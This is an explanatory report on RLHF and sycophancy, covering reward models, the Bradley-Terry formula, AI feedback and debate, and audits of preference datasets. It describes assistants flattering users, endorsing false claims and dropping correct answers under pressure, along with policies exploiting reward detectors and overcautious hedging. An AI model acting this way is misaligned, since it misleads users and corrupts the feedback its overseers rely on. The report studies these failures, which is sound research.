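# Can model-generated data or AI debate reduce reliance on human feedback in fine-tuning?

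## How human feedback is used in fine-tuning, and what replacing it would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of chat assistants use it, alongside other methods, to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. RLHF takes a great deal of paid human work. Another known weakness is that people may favour answers that agree with them, which teaches the assistant to agree. Researchers have proposed giving some of the work to models, which could write training examples, judge answers, or debate each other before a judge.

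### From a pretrained model to an assistant

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, includes an example. The pretrained model GPT-3 was given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It produced more requests for stories, which could plausibly follow such a line on a web page.

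Their remedy was fine-tuning, meaning further training on a much smaller and more deliberate set of material. It had three steps, which remain the basic pattern, and a single prompt is enough to show how they work. Suppose a user is helping with a school poster and asks for a sentence about how astronauts on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China. (They could not. The Wall is far too narrow.)

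In supervised fine-tuning, a paid labeler writes a good reply to a prompt, and developers train the model to reproduce it token by token. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

Next, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the poster prompt for a rater to compare. Answer A is a cheerful sentence about astronauts gazing down at the Wall. Answer B explains that nobody could see the Wall from the Moon and offers a sentence about its length instead. The rater picks B, and the record of that choice is a preference label. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that one of the main reasons such choices are useful is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other. If both answers had repeated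 the legend, the rater could still have picked one, and the label would look the same.

To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

The labels then serve to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$ with scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, it reads:

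$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The chance that one answer is preferred depends only on how far its score is above or below the other's. If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks B is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

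Developers train the reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. For each pair, they minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. A pair changes the model a lot if the model scores it in the wrong order, and very little if the model already scores the winner well above the loser.

A reward model compresses every quality a rater might care about into one number. *Lecture 8*, a lecture published alongside Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among these qualities. The formula does not separate a rater's liking for the truth from a liking for hearing their own view confirmed. If most raters had picked answer A because they believed the legend or found answer B fussy, the same arithmetic would have raised the scores of answers like A.

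The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

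The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. A larger $\beta$ gives the score more weight relative to the penalty. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing for the score makes a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start.

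Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels. So even in ordinary RLHF, people make a limited number of choices, and a model trained on those choices judges the rest. The method worked well enough that others adopted it. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### What counts as sycophancy

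Sycophancy in a chat assistant means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when it should correct or disagree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants and found several forms of it. When a user asked a factual question and tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems also shifted with the user's attachment to the work, so a weak piece might earn praise just because the user said they had written it. Assistants also dropped correct answers under mild pressure. For example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but apologised and switched to India when the researchers expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure.

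Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user's claim is correct. If a user says that China grew the most rice in 2020 and asks whether that is right, the answer is yes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, account for this in their measure. They use a language model as a grader, which first sorts the user's claim by validity, with separate labels for claims that are contested, rest on values or concern private experience. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and a strong challenge to a valid claim counts as a separate fault. In one check, the grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 items.

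In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a wish for approval; the reply moves towards that cue; and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Answer A to the poster prompt meets all three. A warm tone alone does not, nor does a change of mind after the user produces better evidence.

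Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts with the user's view, and social sycophancy, which may leave the judgement alone. There is broad agreement that the substantive kind is undesirable, while the verdict on social sycophancy depends on the context. Shapira and colleagues need something they can prove theorems about, so they take a narrow measure:

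$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}$ is a collection of prompts in which the user's stance is false, and $A(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the answer endorses that stance. This measure covers the poster but leaves out most praise for bad essays. The choice of measure matters when someone claims to have reduced sycophancy, because training a model to contradict everyone would reduce $S(\pi)$ to zero but produce a useless assistant.

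Raters' preference for agreement doesn't explain every case in which a model goes along with a user. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their training set had too few prompts with false premises. If they were right, the way to fix that failure is to add more such prompts, whether humans or models rate the responses.

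### Labels, judgement and standards

Training depends on people in three separate ways: they must produce enough labels, be able to judge answers, and choose the standards.

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. He puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Human labels work best when they compare answers from the current model or a closely related one, so a new model tends to need new labels. Cost also affects quality. Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, which makes disagreement hard to spot.

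Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't improve the raters' judgment. If a thousand raters believe the legend of the Wall, they will all favour answer A. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which keeps out some bad labels but leaves the hard questions unlabeled. On the items they did compare, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste. But some answers are hard for anyone to check directly, and the same paper gives the summary of a whole book as an example.

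Someone also has to decide what a good answer is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects their own preferences as well as their labelers', since they wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They asked labelers to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. For example, it answered that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

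OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, argues that better models will not remove this need. In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules, but it does not settle a trade-off between values. OpenAI has an interest in defending its own document, but the point seems right. A model that knows the exact width of the Wall can still need guidance on how firmly to correct a parent who only wanted a caption.

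### What models could take over

The most direct proposal is to have a model or a program produce the training examples. In a simple case Lambert describes, developers ask a model for a goldfish poem twice, once with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and once without, and mark the poem that follows the instruction as the better answer. This mainly reduces the number of answers and labels that people must supply, though a person still chose the rule about the letter g. When the program already has the right answer, as it can in arithmetic, people don't have to judge the result either.

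Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same pipeline but has a model, instead of a person, read answers A and B and pick one. The model often works from written criteria, such as the principles in Anthropic's Constitutional AI or a rubric, which is a checklist for grading an answer. The standards are then set in the text of the criteria. This again reduces the number of human labels needed, and it may improve judgement where the model is better informed than the raters it replaces. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made data has little noise and more bias. This matters because a larger dataset averages out noise but does not reduce a shared bias.

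Debate, proposed in 2018, has two models argue before a judge in a zero-sum game. The hope is that a judge who would miss an error alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. Debate therefore aims to improve the judge's ability to evaluate answers, and Sharma and colleagues cite it among the methods that might go beyond unaided, non-expert ratings. It does not by itself reduce the number of labels needed, because each debate still ends in a verdict. If a person gives that verdict, they have to read a whole argument, whereas an ordinary rater reads only two answers.

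None of the three replaces human choice of standards. Lambert reports that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic work finds that model-made preference labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Whether a method reduces the need for human feedback and whether it makes the resulting model less sycophantic are separate questions. A labelling model that costs under a cent per verdict but favours agreement as much as the human raters did would save a lot of money without reducing sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data they produce, which might well reduce sycophancy while using at least as much human work as before.

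## What theory says about agreement and the choice of rater

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a bias among raters can make an assistant sycophantic. They first take the reward as given and work out how optimising for it affects the rate at which the assistant agrees with the user, then examine how a reward comes to favour agreement. The derivation does not assume that the raters are human, so it also applies to proposals to replace them with models.

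### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If one ignores the practical limits of training, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Optimisation multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average weight, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

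Now let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A(x,y),\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the starting model's answers that agree tend to have larger weights than its answers that don't. The theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, so it also applies to length or hedging.

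Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the expression simplifies to a comparison of two groups of answers:

$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of answers that agreed before training, $p_0$ is the share that didn't, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights in those groups. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

Suppose the starting model endorses the Great Wall legend in 30% of its answers to the poster prompt. Every endorsement gets a reward of 1, every correction gets 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $m_1$ is $e$, or about 2.72, $m_0$ is 1, and $Z$ is about 1.52. The increase in agreement is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. If the rewards are reversed, agreement falls to about 14%.

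If the model initially endorses the legend only 1% of the time, the original rewards raise that to 2.7%, because $p_1 p_0$ is about 0.01 instead of 0.21. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge is largely unaffected. But with $\beta$ at 5, the same rewards raise agreement from 1% to about 60%.

When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation this average can mislead, because the exponential gives a lot of weight to unusually high rewards. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1, while nine in ten correcting answers get 0 and the rest are excellent and get 5. Correcting answers then average only 0.5, so at $\beta = 0.1$ agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 31%. At $\beta = 1$ the excellent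 corrections dominate and agreement falls to about 7%. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could have the opposite effect.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling. In that case the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A(x,y),\, U_x(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U_x(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Only the ranking matters here. If every endorsement of the legend outscores every correction, even by a tiny margin, the selected answer endorses the legend whenever at least one of the $N$ samples does. Starting from 30%, that means 76% with four samples and more than 99% with sixteen.

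### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The comparisons that create a reward gap are those between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer $y_1$ to the correcting answer $y_0$, convert it to log-odds, and average over pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

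If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. A gap of 1 then means that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. The table applies the two-group formula to raters with different leanings. It starts from 30% agreement and assumes that all answers within a group earn the same reward.

| Rater prefers the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 5 |
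|---|---|---|---|
| 27% of the time | −1 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 45% | −0.2 | 26% | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 34% | 54% |
| 73% | 1 | 54% | 98% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak and uneven preference for agreement in human datasets. That preference could still have a sizeable effect if developers optimise hard, because a slight preference under strong optimisation can have as much effect as a strong preference under weak optimisation.

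How often the agreeing answer wins isn't enough to predict the gap. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so absurd that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction on average. An auditor would need to know how lopsided the choices are as well as which side usually wins.

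Raters may favour agreement because they find the agreeing answer more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake and pick the answer that matches their own belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that shared mistakes cause the most bias when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. If they are right, having a different person label the answers could remove some of the bias without a model judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sketches a similar route from preferences to reward for bias with another cause, shifts in the rater's own state.

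### Idealisations and experiments

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and optimisation that reaches the exact solution. Real reward models have limited data and capacity. Real preferences also may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case even the sign of the gap can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316 but the best-fitting reward penalises it by 0.066. They also prove that the gap favours agreement if the raters lean towards it strongly enough compared with the error in the fit.

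Another simplification, probably more important in practice, is that the theory treats the reward for each prompt separately, while a real reward model generalises from one prompt to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of correct user claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favour agreement in general. The reward model could therefore favour the legend even if raters were impartial about the Great Wall. The theory also takes the initial 30% as given, so it doesn't explain sycophancy that a model picked up in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

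Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions to which a user adds a mistaken suggestion or challenges the model's first answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average than the accurate ones on 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

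So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Some of the measured gap may come from style, because the instruction to support the user could make the tone more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contains a false claim. For example, one user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

In a second experiment, they sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a separate model. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is not very surprising, because the same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting, but it suggests that the gap carries over from answers written on instruction to answers a model gives without it. A checkpoint trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also agreed with users more often than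 the model it started from.

### Whether a model would be a better rater

Shapira and colleagues write that their analysis "provides evidence in support of non-human feedback paradigms", and cite Constitutional AI and debate among the examples. The theorems give developers a reason to look for a rater with a smaller or reversed reward gap, but they don't on their own show that a model is such a rater. In the worked example, replacing people who prefer agreement 73% of the time with a model that prefers it 60% of the time would lower the final rate from 54% to 39%. A model that prefers agreement 80% of the time would raise it to 63%.

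The experiments don't show whether AI raters favour agreement, because Shapira and colleagues used only reward models trained on human comparisons and deliberately excluded any trained on AI feedback. Either result is plausible. A model judge may correctly identify the legend as false, and it has no stake in a prompt that someone else wrote. But it may also have learned to favour agreement from its own human feedback, and its instructions can have the same effect, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with rubrics that stress values such as empathy. With automatic checks of correctness, favouring agreement is clearly a fault. A maths checker that rewards a wrong answer because the user suggested it can be repaired, but most conversations have no such checker.

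*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) provides a small piece of direct evidence. Papadatos and Freedman had the open model OpenChat-3.5 comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how far its praise followed the user's opinion. When they used UltraRM, a reward model trained on a mix of human and model-made labels, to pick the best of $N$ answers, sycophancy increased with $N$. When they used Starling-RM, whose preference labels all came from a model, sycophancy decreased with $N$.

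That is limited evidence in favour of model raters, because the two reward models also differ in size and training data, and the Starling test covered only 100 poems. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. They also note that the model that produced its training labels was prone to sycophancy. Starling-LM, an assistant trained from OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5.

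### Keeping the human labels and correcting the reward

Developers could instead keep the human labels and remove the advantage that agreement has in the reward. Shapira and colleagues require that training must not make the model endorse a false claim more often than it did at the start. Among all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can reach it by running RLHF with a penalty subtracted from the reward of every answer that endorses a false claim:

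$$\lambda^\star(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of endorsing the legend and holds agreement at 30%. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero. The penalty doesn't change the rankings within each group, so a clear correction still scores higher than a clumsy one. It also doesn't reduce the original 30% of answers that endorse the legend, because the condition only prevents an increase.

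A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Both versions require a detector that identifies false claims and the answers that endorse them. Any such detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them, for instance by endorsing a false claim through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training.

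Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar idea. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activations, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. The probe needed only 398 examples, many of them synthetic. For one set, GPT-4 wrote a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer to each of 53 questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. They used another set to train the probe not to penalise agreement with a user who was right.

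On 300 poems, selecting the best of $N$ answers with the corrected UltraRM reward reduced sycophancy as $N$ rose to 32, whereas selecting with the original reward increased it. This shows that a small amount of targeted data can counteract a bias in a reward model trained partly on human labels. But the test covered only best-of-N sampling and feedback on poems, and Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with general performance for later work.

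More recent results give some reason for caution about linear methods. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, several of them near the top of a standard leaderboard, and found that sycophancy persisted. They tried to remove each bias by finding the corresponding direction in a model's activations and deleting it. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of answers, but they class sycophancy among the biases that are hard to correct this simply. They suggest that unwanted features in preference data are entangled with signs of quality, so deleting one direction may redirect a bias instead of removing it. The two findings are compatible because a penalty works differently, by actively pushing against sycophancy, but a probe that works on poems may not work everywhere.

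A third approach is to find the biased labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start with a small validation set of comparisons they trust. An influence function estimates how the reward model's error on that set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Labels that would increase the error may be biased, so people can inspect or reverse them.

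To test this, they took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and flipped about 4% of the labels to favour sycophantic answers. Their validation set had 171 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. The method reached an AUC of 0.711, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 71% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the other scoring methods reached about 60%. At the same false-alarm rate, the method also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

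An AUC of 0.711 is accurate enough for deciding which labels to recheck first, but not for correcting them automatically. When planted labels make up only about 4% of the data, many of the labels the method flags will be sound. Min and colleagues also examined unaltered data, where human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. That validation set was designed to expose a preference for long answers, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds naturally occurring sycophantic labels. The method could save people from rereading a whole dataset, but someone still has to assemble trusted comparisons that closely resemble the training data.

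## Whether human labels are the source of sycophancy

Audits of preference labels and measurements of sycophancy at different points in training only partly support the assumption that assistants become sycophantic because of human raters' labels. Proposals to replace those raters often rely on this assumption. If models already defer to users before anyone compares their answers, a new rater can help only by training the habit out.

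### Early evidence

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models questions from users who first introduced themselves and stated their views, for example on politics or philosophy. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's view. According to a review of this history in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already did this, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023, those models showed little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

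Sharma and colleagues looked at the labels themselves. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

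$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature mattered to the raters. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer won, and it stayed near the top when the researchers left out parts of the data or individual features. But the effects were small, with no feature changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

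This regression doesn't show whether raters rewarded agreement with users who were wrong, because it gives matching the user's beliefs the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. It also weights truthfulness separately, so the estimate for matching beliefs compares answers that GPT-4 judged equally truthful. In that case, it is often reasonable to prefer the answer closer to the user's view.

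To study undeserved agreement, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that diamonds form from coal. In each prompt, a user stated one of these misconceptions and asked for a comment. They compared a sycophantic reply with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake. To make the sycophantic replies as convincing as they could, they generated 4,096 for each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

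The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Much of the 95% figure is therefore probably due to how terse the bare corrections were.

Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes probably came from not knowing which reply was right rather than from a wish for validation. A more knowledgeable judge, human or model, could help with that. The test was deliberately harder than ordinary training, though, where few comparisons contain a falsehood selected from thousands for its persuasiveness.

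Sharma and colleagues also sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. This reduced how often the selected answers followed a user's wrong guess or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same reward model did better still when the researchers began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant promised it. The exchange added no new labels, so the reward model could apparently already distinguish less sycophantic answers but by default gave that difference too little weight.

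The gap was larger when they told the model generating the answers to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer the ordinary reward model scored highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced that to about 25%.

Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed. It already did both when that training started, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. They also point out that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it.

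### Agreement when the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta addressed the main weakness of the regression by checking whether the user's claim was valid. Their labelling guide gives the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space as an example of an invalid one. They applied their grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website who compare answers from two models. Community Alignment, built to study diverse values, has annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

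The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. They split each four-way choice into pairs. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
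|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. An earlier study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also found small differences in this direction in four preference datasets.

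If raters like flattery, they should prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. The gaps for particular kinds of claim show no consistent pattern of this sort:

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
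| Invalid, from a user open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

Raters in all three datasets preferred answers that agreed with valid factual claims, as a good assistant's answers should. They differed most over invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred answers that agreed with such claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable ones. But when a user with an invalid claim seemed open to correction, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned towards answers that corrected the claim.

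This is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their results weaken the simple causal explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They suggest that the preference depends on who the annotators are, which examples they see and what instructions they receive. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, prefer agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, but it is only suggestive because the datasets differ in many other ways.

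Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often the preferred answer contained inappropriate agreement and the other did not, then subtracted the reverse. The difference was +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences are small partly because both answers were judged the same way in at least 80% of pairs. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena. In the worked example from the previous section, a 55% preference for agreement was enough to raise its rate from 30% to 54% under strong optimisation. The audit therefore makes it less plausible that a general preference for flattery explains sycophancy, but it does not show that the remaining bias is harmless.

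The raters also disliked answers that wrongly contradicted them. When only one of two answers strongly challenged a valid claim, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the other about 74% of the time, but they favored inappropriate agreement only 55% of the time. Some of their apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being told they are wrong when they are right.

Community Alignment's overall gap is close to zero, but among annotators in the United States it was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones. The estimate for invalid claims is rough because it comes from only 375 pairs, but a larger gap for invalid claims is the opposite of what is wanted. Anyone using the dataset to reduce sycophancy would want to check those labels before relying on the small overall gap.

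The results also depend on a model's judgement about which claims are valid and which answers endorse them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other grading models, the overall gaps stayed positive in all three datasets, but the graders agreed only moderately about individual answers. Of the answers all three graded, the default grader labelled 42.1% as inappropriate agreement, while the most lenient labelled 30.6%. Random grading errors would tend to make a real preference look smaller, and errors shared by all the graders could make it look smaller or larger.

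### Sycophancy before and after fine-tuning

If human preferences are the source of sycophancy, it should be rare before a model learns from them. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from five model families. For some families, they tested checkpoints from after each of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so they could see when sycophancy appeared.

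The experiment used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. The model answered each question once without a suggestion and once with one, such as "I think the answer is B". The sycophancy test suggested wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly without a suggestion.

The gap is how far the model's original answer is ahead of the suggested one, measured in log-odds. If $\hat a$ is the original answer, $x$ is the suggested one and $p_0$ gives the probabilities without a suggestion, then:

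$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

Here $\text{gap}_s$ is the gap after the suggestion $s$, so the push is how much the suggestion reduced the gap. A flip happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

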